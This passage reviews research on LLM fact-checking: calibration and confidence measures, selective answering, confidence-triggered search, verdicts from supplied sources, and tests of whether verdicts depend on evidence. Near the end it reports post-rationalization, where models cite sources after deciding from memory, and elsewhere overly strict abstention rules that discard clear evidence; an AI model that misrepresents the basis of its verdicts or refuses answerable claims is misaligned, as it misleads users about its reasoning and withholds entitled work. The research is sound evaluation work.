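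Merely offering an "unknown" option has a much smaller effect. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced each correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option in 38% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 37%, Mistral-7B in 24%, GPT-5 in 19% and LLaMA-3-8B in 16%. Otherwise, the models nearly always picked one of the wrong answers.

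The questions in this test still contained enough information to work out the answer, but the correct answer was not among the options. A model that knew the answer could reasonably have rejected "insufficient information" as false and chosen the closest remaining option, so "none of the above" would have been a fairer label. The result is better evidence that models favour substantive answers than that they cannot recognise missing evidence.

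### How to measure calibration

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the verdict is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts there that are correct:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of verdicts, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 would mean that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

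A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every claim has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help anyone decide which verdicts to double-check. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. This is the ROC-AUC of the previous section applied to the model's own mistakes, and it gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

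### Stated confidence, label probabilities and repeated answers

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one, but the number it writes may not match the probability it assigns to its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options each. For all five small open models in their main comparison, average stated confidence was between 60 and 78 percentage points higher than accuracy.

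| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, label probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On four easier tests, the two kinds of calibration error were usually about equal, or the error for stated confidence was lower. The models therefore overstated their confidence most on the questions they found hardest. Sometimes they gave no usable number. With one prompt wording, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's answers on a test of film-review sentiment stated a confidence that software could read.

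Label probabilities depend on whether they are rescaled to sum to 1, which papers do not always report. If a model assigns 0.03 to "True", 0.01 to "False", and the rest to words that might begin an explanation, its raw confidence in "True" is 3%. Dividing by the total for the two labels, as Lu and Setiawan did for P(true), gives 75%. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these methods changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066 for the same answers. Two papers that report label-probability calibration may therefore not be comparable even if they tested the same model.

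Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a similar gap between stated confidence and probability in their test with the correct answers removed. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but it assigned its chosen option a probability of only 28%. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but both were much too high because it chose the only acceptable option 38% of the time. OpenAI did not make GPT-5's probabilities available.

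A third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and measure how often they agree. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on 200 specialist medical questions with Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement across five answers had an AUROC of 0.522, while stated confidence and the probability of the top answer both scored about 0.39. Repetition did not help much because it can only expose errors that vary between attempts, and the model often gave the same wrong answer each time.

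Newer and larger models can be much better calibrated on ordinary questions. When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5 got 82.8% of Tahermazandarani and colleagues' questions right and stated an average confidence of 80.9%, for a calibration error of 0.04. GPT-4o got 78.4% right with an average confidence of 90.9%, and Mistral-7B got 49.8% right with an average confidence of 98.7%. Adding a warning that the clinical information might be incomplete barely changed these figures. When all the options were wrong, GPT-5 still did not abstain, though its average confidence fell to 69%.

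Current models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text and stated how confident they were. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and named the wrong person with 80% confidence or more in under 0.5% of answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time. Naming authors is a very different task from checking claims, so these numbers may not carry over, but they show that not all recent models are overconfident.

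### Model size and the NEI label

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested the confidence and accuracy of nine models in fact-checking 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The smaller models were more confident but less accurate than the larger ones. Organisations with little money tend to use small models, so they may get the least accurate verdicts with the fewest warnings of uncertainty. The gaps in performance were widest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South.

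In their smaller comparison, He and colleagues found the opposite. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) correctly identified fewer NEI claims than models with 3 billion. Qwen2.5-7B labelled many of them "refute", the error that the LLMpedia prompt warns against. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result does not conflict with a trend across a much wider range of sizes. In the tests by Saju and colleagues, the larger LLaMA declined to give a verdict more than twice as often as the smaller one. Size is an unreliable guide in any case. On standard medical exam questions, She and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.815 for MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion parameters, and 0.542 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion.

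He and colleagues also compared the models' scores for their chosen labels with how often the labels were right. "Support" and "refute" verdicts with high scores were more accurate than those with low scores. For NEI, the relationship was reversed in both the Qwen and the Llama models. He and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A model may give NEI a high score because the passages it found do not settle the claim, even though it missed a passage that does. Its score would then reflect only the passages it found, while the reference label depends on the whole collection. Confident "support" and "refute" verdicts have a different weakness, in that they may not depend on the evidence at all, since some verdicts stay the same when testers remove it.

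### Answering only above a threshold

If confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, it can be used for selective fact-checking, in which the system gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. It passes the other claims to a person or leaves them open. Coverage measures the share of claims that receive a verdict, and selective accuracy measures the share of those verdicts that are right.

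Suppose a checker would get 80 of 100 claims right if it answered them all. If it answered only the 60 claims it is most confident about, it might get 57 right. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and the error rate among its verdicts falls from 20% to 5%. Raising the confidence threshold further would usually reduce both again. If the checker's confidence is well calibrated, the best threshold is the t in the scoring rule above, so someone who considers a wrong verdict three times as bad as a right one is good should set it at 75%.

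Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system that makes this decision without a numerical threshold. GPT-5.4 searched the web and scholarly databases, ran code where that could settle a claim, and then chose "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The test had 95 claims, 57 of them true. The system answered 89 (93.7% coverage) and got 87 of these right (97.8% selective accuracy). The same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain got 93 of the 95 right (97.9%).

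Both versions therefore made two errors. The selective system abstained on six claims, of which the version that had to answer got at least four right. No penalty for wrong verdicts, however large, would make the selective system the better choice on this test. Yang presents the abstentions as caution about weak evidence, because five of the six rested on web pages, news or forums rather than papers or official documents. But the system relied on such sources for most claims, including many that it answered.

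The claims were also too easy to show much benefit from abstaining. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 right from memory alone, with a calibration error of 0.022, so there were few errors to avoid. Selective checking could help more on a set like AVeriTeC, where GPT-4o was wrong on nearly half the claims when given a single prompt and no evidence.

### Searching only when unsure

Instead of abstaining, an unsure model can look for evidence. This is confidence-triggered retrieval, and it avoids needless searches when the model already knows the answer. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, base the decision on two signals. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". A model that assigns 0.6 to "true" and 0.2 to "false" has a certainty of 0.4. (If its two likeliest next words both mean the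 same verdict, certainty is set to 1.)

To measure consistency, the method prompts the model to explain the claim assuming it is true, and again assuming it is false. Another model estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its explanations of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should mention Canberra under both assumptions, and so agree. One weakness of this measure is that a model that follows the instructions and argues each side will produce contradictory explanations even if it has learned the correct answer.

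The two signals together determine what happens next:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | answer from memory | search on the points of conflict |
| Low certainty | work out what information is missing, then search for it | search repeatedly, reviewing the results each time |

Combining the signals gave better calibration than asking the model how sure it was. On SciFact, Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error fell from 0.235 with stated confidence to 0.129 with the combined signals. On HoVER, a set of claims that each draw on several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 0.394 to 0.208.

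The verdicts mostly improved as well. Wang and colleagues compared their method with FIRE, an earlier system that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. With GPT-4o on SciFact, F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for true claims and from 0.58 to 0.62 for false ones. The gains were larger on HoVER, from 0.39 to 0.52 for true claims and from 0.66 to 0.76 for false ones. But FIRE did better on false HoVER claims with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on false SciFact claims with Mistral-7B.

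She and colleagues found that this approach can fail on the questions where a search would help most. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 medical multiple-choice questions, with and without documents from a collection of 10,000. They measured whether the model's confidence without documents predicted which answers were right.

| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
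|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam (MedQA) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology (MMLU-Pro) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist (MedXpertQA) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence worked well on the first two sets, where documents made little difference. On the specialist questions, documents raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but confidence was almost useless for deciding when to fetch them. She and colleagues tried every threshold in steps of 0.05, and the best one made the model search every time. Five methods of correcting the confidence scores afterwards raised the AUROC to 0.507 at most.

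Part of this failure comes from how little Qwen2.5-32B knew. The specialist questions had ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right, and most of the model's correct answers were probably lucky. No confidence score can identify lucky guesses in advance. A well-calibrated model would have reported low confidence on nearly all of these questions and rightly searched before answering them.

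Luck explains less of the result for newer models, which answered more questions correctly. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly from memory, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614 on the specialist questions. GLM-5.1 fell from 0.842 to 0.538. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.408 on the specialist questions, so its stated confidence tended to be higher when its answer was wrong. These were exam questions rather than claims, and the newer models answered only 200 from each set. Wang and colleagues had some success on SciFact, which is also scientific, so the subject alone does not determine whether confidence is usable.

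A threshold that works on familiar questions may therefore let a model answer from memory on unfamiliar ones, where it most needs evidence. She and colleagues recommend searching by default unless someone has tested the model's confidence on the same kind of question. For Qwen2.5-32B, searching every time lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the broader medical questions and raised it by 11.2 points on the specialist ones.

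## Verdicts when the source is supplied

A model that has the right document in its prompt does not need to remember the answer or search for it. It still has to find the part of the document that bears on the claim and judge whether the two match. (A separate question is whether the model uses the document at all.)

### From passage to label

Suppose the claim is "Daily walking halves the risk of falls in people over 80", and the source is a study of people aged 65 to 79. Over one year, 18% of those who walked daily had a fall, compared with 24% of those who did stretching exercises. The checker has to find this result, which may be a single sentence in a long paper, and then compare it with each part of the claim.

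The right label is NEI (not enough information), because nobody in the study was over 80. The reduction in the study, from 24% to 18%, is also a quarter rather than a half, and it was measured over one year, a limit the claim doesn't mention. The study compared walking with stretching, whereas a reader of the claim would probably imagine a comparison with no exercise. A checker that compared only the numbers would answer "refuted", which would be right only if the claim were about the same people and the same comparison as the study.

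The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to match the entity, event, period and population before comparing values, and to convert units so that 1 km and 1,000 m agree. A figure for a different year does not by itself refute the claim. If the claim is that somebody said something, the model checks the speaker, the words and the time, not whether the statement was true. A claim is "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any part of it, but "supported" only if the evidence supports all of it.

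Most prompts are much shorter. Niwa and colleagues define the three labels and add the instructions "Base your judgement on the evidence text" and "Do not rely on outside knowledge beyond it." The model returns only a label, so a reader cannot tell which of the steps it carried out, if any.

### The same claims with and without sources

Niwa and colleagues used the same claims in every condition, so their results show how much each kind of source helps. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, starts from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models and used one of these models, Meta's Llama 3 8B, to split the answers into claims. For example, one question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one of the resulting claims was the false statement that it normally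 costs money.

Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages. The pages came from an approved list of 1,397 domains, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers. Niwa and colleagues left out two fact-checking sites to reduce leakage. If only one annotator found evidence that settled a claim, the claim got that annotator's label. Removing opinions and other claims that nobody could check left 1,738 claims, of which 929 were supported, 250 refuted and 559 NEI.

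The comparison covered four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives macro-F1 when the prompt contained the claim and the evidence but no other context.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Page text | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
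| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

The weakest model with the deciding passage scored higher (0.691) than the strongest model without it (0.600). The best score with the passage was still only 0.770, although the annotators had already done the searching and most of the reading. The remaining errors must come from comparing the passage with the claim, or from debatable reference labels.

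Scores fell to between 0.569 and 0.718 when models received the page text (up to 6,000 characters) instead of the deciding passage. This drop, which measures the effect of having to find the relevant part, was statistically significant for every model except Qwen3-Swallow.

The next drop, from one page to several, measures how much worse the models do when they have to choose a source. Each page is cut to 600 characters, so the total amount of text is about the same as before. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing, while the four open models lost between 0.046 and 0.111. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.08 with the deciding passage and 0.25 with several pages. A test that supplies only the deciding passage therefore makes a small open model look nearly as good as a large commercial one. With several pages, Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better than with no evidence.

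The scores may be too high when the model is given the deciding passage. Annotators recorded no passage for NEI claims, and Niwa and colleagues do not explain what the model receives instead. If that part of the prompt is left empty, the model can identify NEI claims from the missing passage, without assessing any evidence.

### When the prompt includes the rest of the answer

Each claim in JSFactCheckBench came from a longer answer, and in practice a checker would often see the whole answer. Niwa and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the original question and the full answer in the prompt. They warned the model that the answer might be wrong and was included only to clarify things such as pronouns.

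The warning did little to help the open models. With the deciding passage still in the prompt, LLM-jp-4's share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, although that label was correct for only 53% of the claims. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370. The other three open models fell to between 0.334 and 0.352, close to the 0.313 expected from random guessing. Macro-F1 fell by 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and by 0.01 for Sonnet 5. The open models appear to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. Someone who pastes an entire article into a small model and asks about one sentence may run into the same problem.

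Adding the date when the annotators' evidence was collected had a much smaller effect. It changed macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and the change was significant for only three of the open models.

The models' overall scores were also higher than their scores on the claims that matter most, those that directly answered the question. Niwa and colleagues compared these claims with ones that added supporting detail. With the page text supplied, all six models were less accurate on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but it judged only 67.0% of the direct answers correctly, compared with 77.0% of the supporting details. The two groups had nearly the same mix of labels, so label mix does not explain the gap.

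### Length and position

A longer source can lower accuracy even when it contains the right evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tests this with five open models and three sets of claims, using only the labels "supported" and "refuted". Compared with answering from memory, giving the models just the claim and the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points on FEVEROUS, but by only 1 to 10 points on HoVER, where a model still has to combine facts from several pages.

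The researchers then surrounded the evidence with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and moved the evidence through eleven positions between the start and the end. These are the results for two of the models on FEVEROUS, with the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 62% | 64% |
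| Claim and evidence, no filler | 82% | 82% |
| Evidence at the start | 69–75% | 80–84% |
| Evidence in the middle | 52–63% | 76–83% |
| Evidence at the end | 67–76% | 70–81% |

Qwen2.5-7B was right 52% of the time when the evidence was in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt. That is ten percentage points worse than with no evidence and close to guessing, because half the claims were true. Qwen3-32B was much steadier and always did better with the evidence than without it. Most models did best with the evidence near the start or end of the prompt. Accuracy usually fell as the prompt grew, but the two Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

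Position may explain some of the loss in JSFactCheckBench, where the deciding passage is in the middle of 6,000 characters of page text, but Niwa and colleagues did not test this by moving the passage. Text about llamas is also an imperfect substitute for the rest of a real document because it is easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas the other pages of a medical paper may describe similar patients, doses and results.

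### Selected sentences from a scientific source

Selecting a few sentences from the source before asking for a verdict can keep the input short. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) used this method on 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. Software chose the five sentences in each source text that were closest to the claim in meaning and wording. In a trial on other SciFact claims, the five sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence 94% of the time.

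Three open models then judged the claims from the same sentences. The prompt's instructions were to use only the supplied evidence and to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". The study also tested a smaller natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

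| Model | Macro-F1 | Supported claims found | Contradicted claims found | NEI claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| NLI model | 0.316 | 68% | 89% | 5% |

Qwen3 and Llama were both right on about 81% of claims, but Llama missed most of the contradictions. Mistral labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims "supported", while Qwen3 did so for two. Qwen3's main fault was answering "not enough information" (NEI) for a third of the supported claims. Qwen3 is the better choice for screening a manuscript for false statements, even though it sends many supported claims back for review.

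The NLI model processed one sentence at a time, and the rule that combined its five results compared only the probabilities of support and contradiction. When all five sentences were irrelevant, a tiny leftover probability could therefore decide the verdict. The comparison between labels is also confounded by dataset, because every contradicted claim came from SciFact and every NEI claim from CliniFact. A model's poor results on contradicted claims may partly reflect difficulty with SciFact.

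### Abstracts and full papers

Abstracts are short and usually free to read, but they leave out many results and may state the main one too firmly. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles claimed their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. A checker that reads only the abstract may therefore miss the authors' doubts. Thelwall did not test verdicts, and the ratings come from one model and one publisher's journals.

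Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, built a system that opens the full paper only when the abstract does not settle the claim. It works in two stages:

- GPT-5.4 compares the claim with the abstract. If it answers "supports" or "contradicts", that is the final verdict.
- If it answers NEI, software finds the full paper, divides it into chunks and picks up to two that are most similar to the claim. GPT-4 then gives the final verdict from these passages and the abstract.

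The models were chosen for their different labelling tendencies. Given only abstracts for 565 claims, GPT-5.4 labelled 33% of the supported claims "not enough information" (NEI), which made it a cautious choice for a first pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended towards the opposite error, labelling 34% of the NEI claims "supports". The older GPT-4 was the most balanced of the four models tested.

The final test had 91 claims based on sentences in which one paper cites another. The first stage settled 61 and got 57 right. The other 30 went on to the second stage, which used the full text. It gave 13 a correct firm verdict and 7 a wrong one, and left 10 as NEI, correctly in 9 cases. Overall accuracy was 86.7%, about four claims better than the 82.2% for GPT-4 reading abstracts alone.

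Access to the full text does not explain the whole gain. When one model handled both stages, GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.2% to 81.3%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 81.1% to 82.4%. GPT-5.4 improved more, from 74.4% to 79.1%, but was still less accurate than the combination. The choice of passages also mattered. Accuracy was 83.3% when GPT-5.4 selected passages from the paper itself, perhaps because it picked text that was on topic but was not evidence.

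The reference labels may understate the value of full papers because they are based only on whether the abstract settles the claim. A claim labelled NEI could have clear support in a results table, so some of the seven "wrong" verdicts could be correct about the paper as a whole. Full papers were also harder to get. The system found the abstract for 95% of 412 cited papers and the full text for 81%.

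A model that can read a whole paper does not necessarily do better than one that reads selected passages. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, tested both on 500 claims extracted from research manuscripts, all of them supported. OpenAI's o4-mini got 86.6% right with the whole manuscript and 90.4% with the best method of selecting passages. (The whole-manuscript test left out papers that were too long for the model.)

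Claims from peer reviews of such manuscripts were much harder. When given selected passages, no model got more than 51% right against reference labels based on the manuscript, or more than 32% against labels based on the authors' discussion with the reviewers. The second score is lower partly because the discussion labels reflect things the authors knew about their work but left out of the manuscript. Of the 800 claims, 359 were undetermined based on the manuscript, compared with only 84 based on the discussion.

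### Cancer variants and the value of specialist training

Checking a claim about cancer research often requires the full text of the study. CIViC is a public database of what genetic changes (variants) in tumours mean for treatment, diagnosis and prognosis. Its entries link a variant, a disease and often a drug to a published study. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* that 61% of CIViC's clinically relevant claims depend on results or tables that do not appear in the abstract.

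Reisle and colleagues built a benchmark, CIViC-Fact, by having experts mark the sentences and tables behind 1,119 claims. They added faulty claims that imitate data-entry mistakes, such as replacing a disease with a broader or narrower one. With the right evidence supplied, GPT-4.1 labelled 74% of claims correctly and Gemini 2.5 labelled 72%. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 89% after training on the benchmark's examples. Its accuracy was 85% when software selected the passages.

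The small Llama learned in training how strict the database is, including that a slightly too general disease name calls for NEI. The other models had to infer this from the prompt, so the result does not mean that the small Llama understood cancer better than GPT-4.1. Simpler classifiers that cannot write explanations reached 86% after the same kind of training. Experts also disagreed about strictness. They gave the same label 77.9% of the time, and 88% of their disagreements were between NEI and one of the firm labels, often over whether a reader could reasonably infer a missing detail.

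Training improved the labels more than the explanations. Experts found 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations helpful with at most minor problems, compared with 39% to 45% for the Llama models. GPT-4.1 still made major errors in 14% of its explanations. In one, it said a study had tested ibuprofen when the study had not. In another case, Gemini used the genetic code printed beside a variant's name to work out that a paper had once mistyped S80N as S80I.

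### Errors in numbers, conditions and scope

The errors that remain when claims are checked against a supplied source are often small changes to a true statement. Reisle and colleagues ran their trained model on 1,431 database entries, and it flagged 278. Of the flagged entries they could review, 66 needed corrections and had not already been rejected. The most common problem, in 29 cases, was the wrong level of detail. One entry listed "ECSCR expression" where the study concerned overexpression of that gene, and another gave "breast cancer" instead of "breast ductal carcinoma". Another 17 needed a combination of variants instead of a single variant, mostly because the database had only recently begun to allow combinations. Sixteen had ordinary human errors, such as the wrong disease or a drug that the study had not tested.

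The model also missed some errors. In a random sample of 90 entries, experts found errors in 4 of the 14 it had flagged and 3 of the 76 it had not. Experts can therefore use the flags to decide which entries to check first.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes similar near misses in statements about European heart guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted, without knowing its verdicts, and found five errors:

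| What the guideline states | What the accepted claim stated |
|---|---|
| A heart-rate threshold of 170 beats per minute | 175 beats per minute (in two answers) |
| A blood-pressure target that includes 130 mmHg | A target that excludes 130 |
| A Class IIa recommendation | A Class I recommendation, the strongest kind |
| A limited group of patients for whom exercise is low-risk | A broader group, with additional genetic types |

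Each of the five claims was close enough to the guideline that a hurried reader might accept it, but a doctor who acted on it could treat the wrong patient. A second model rejected three of the five. After weighting the sample, the study estimates that about 3% of all accepted claims were wrong.

Such errors are hard to catch because the claim and the source share most of their words. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists reliance on shared words among the main faults of a checking model with only a billion parameters. The model also confused negations and dates, failed to combine facts from different sentences, and invented justifications. It wrongly rejected some claims because the document did not spell out every detail.

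Pavlíček and colleagues give an example of such strictness in larger models. The claim is that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque were sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence describes the attack and the sentence but doesn't name the men. A model with 9 billion parameters answered "supported", matching the fact-checkers' label, and described the missing names as a minor gap. Two models about three times as large answered NEI. That answer fits the instruction to require evidence for the whole claim, and would be safer if the names were wrong.

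### Larger models, repeated votes and divided roles

Pavlíček and colleagues used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, including the bacon claim, to test whether more computation improves verdicts when the evidence is fixed. They supplied the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had written down, mixed with passages about other claims, and no method could search for more. They compared single models of different sizes with two ways of using a model repeatedly.

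In the first method, the same model judged the claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the most common verdict was used. In the second, called a Tribunal, two model calls proposed quotations for or against the claim, and software checked that the quotations were real. An "auditor" model then judged what each quotation showed, without being told which side it was meant to support. Fixed rules turned the auditor's findings into a verdict, or into an abstention if no finding passed.

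| Method | Correct, of 300 | "Supported", "refuted" or "conflicting" verdicts | Share of those verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, asked once | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |

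The smallest model, with 9B parameters, was the most accurate when each model was asked once. The 27B Qwen model was slightly more reliable when it gave a firm verdict, but it answered "not enough information" (NEI) on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. This is weak evidence that smaller models are better checkers, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and turned off their step-by-step reasoning. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, the larger model of each family generally handled long prompts better.

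Voting produced ten more correct verdicts than a single reading but required about five times as much text processing. The Tribunal did worse than a single reading because it abstained on 132 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried using the Tribunal's verdict when it was firm and the 9B model's verdict otherwise. This combination gave 195 correct verdicts and required slightly more text processing than voting. The Tribunal records quotations that a person can inspect, but nobody has yet checked whether they justify its verdicts.

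The Tribunal's rules sometimes blocked obvious answers. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single models correctly answered "refuted". The auditor in one version of the Tribunal agreed, but a rule required the claim to state the period the figures covered, and it stated none. All six versions abstained. A strict rule about dates can prevent a false refutation, as in the walking example, but it also discards evidence even when no plausible change of date would make the claim true.

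Changing the auditor affected the results far more than changing the models that proposed quotations. Using a different company's model as the auditor did not make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen and Gemma models, working alone, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong label on 115 of them.

A second checker that makes different mistakes can also lower accuracy if the rule for combining the verdicts is too cautious. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues accepted "supported" or "contradicted" only when the language model and the NLI model agreed, and otherwise answered NEI. For Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones, and macro-F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.739.

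## Tests of whether the verdict depends on the supplied evidence

A model that receives the right passage, gives the right verdict and cites the right sentence may still have taken the verdict from memory. Suppose the claim is "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", and one sentence of the supplied page confirms it. A model that learned this in training can decide on "supported" without using the page, then cite the confirming sentence. Its label and citation would be the same if it had based the verdict on the page.

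Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited text supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that text. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model chooses an answer first and attaches a matching source afterwards. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they considered necessary and found a lower rate, about one in seven citations on questions about Wikipedia material. They also found that search agents trained with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from.

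A fact-checking model can cite a source but base its verdict on what it learned in training. This does little harm when what it learned is correct, but when a claim concerns a new study or a fact that has since changed, the model will repeat outdated information. Researchers therefore try to measure evidence dependence, the degree to which a verdict changes when they remove the evidence for it.

### Deleting the evidence and asking again

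Deng and colleagues measure it with a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE), "ablation" being the usual word for removing a part to see what changes. The prompt tells the model to judge strictly from the supplied text. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the claim and a set of sentences, and returns a label and the sentences it relied on.
2. The software deletes those sentences from the set.
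3. The model judges the same claim again from what is left.
4. The software deletes whatever the model cited this time, and the cycle continues until there have been four rounds of deletion.

Every claim has the reference label "supported" or "refuted." Once the deciding sentences are removed, a checker that depends on its evidence should change its verdict to "not enough information" (NEI) and not change it back. Instead, the models often kept their original verdict and cited an unrelated sentence, no sentence, or a sentence number that did not exist.

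Three measures summarise the result. If a₀ is the accuracy of the first verdicts and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each round of deletion, then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Deng and colleagues multiply all three scores by 100, and higher is better for each. The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because a high score means the model retained few of its verdicts. Falling accuracy is a good sign here, because the right answer to the prompt has changed to NEI but the reference label has not.

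On FEVER, the set of claims about Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini starts with an accuracy of 87.24%. Its immediate sensitivity is 54.91, so after the first deletion removes the sentences it cited, it still gives the original correct label on about 39% of all claims (87.24% × (1 − 0.5491)). Its end-state retention is 78.21, so it still does so on 19% of claims after four rounds.

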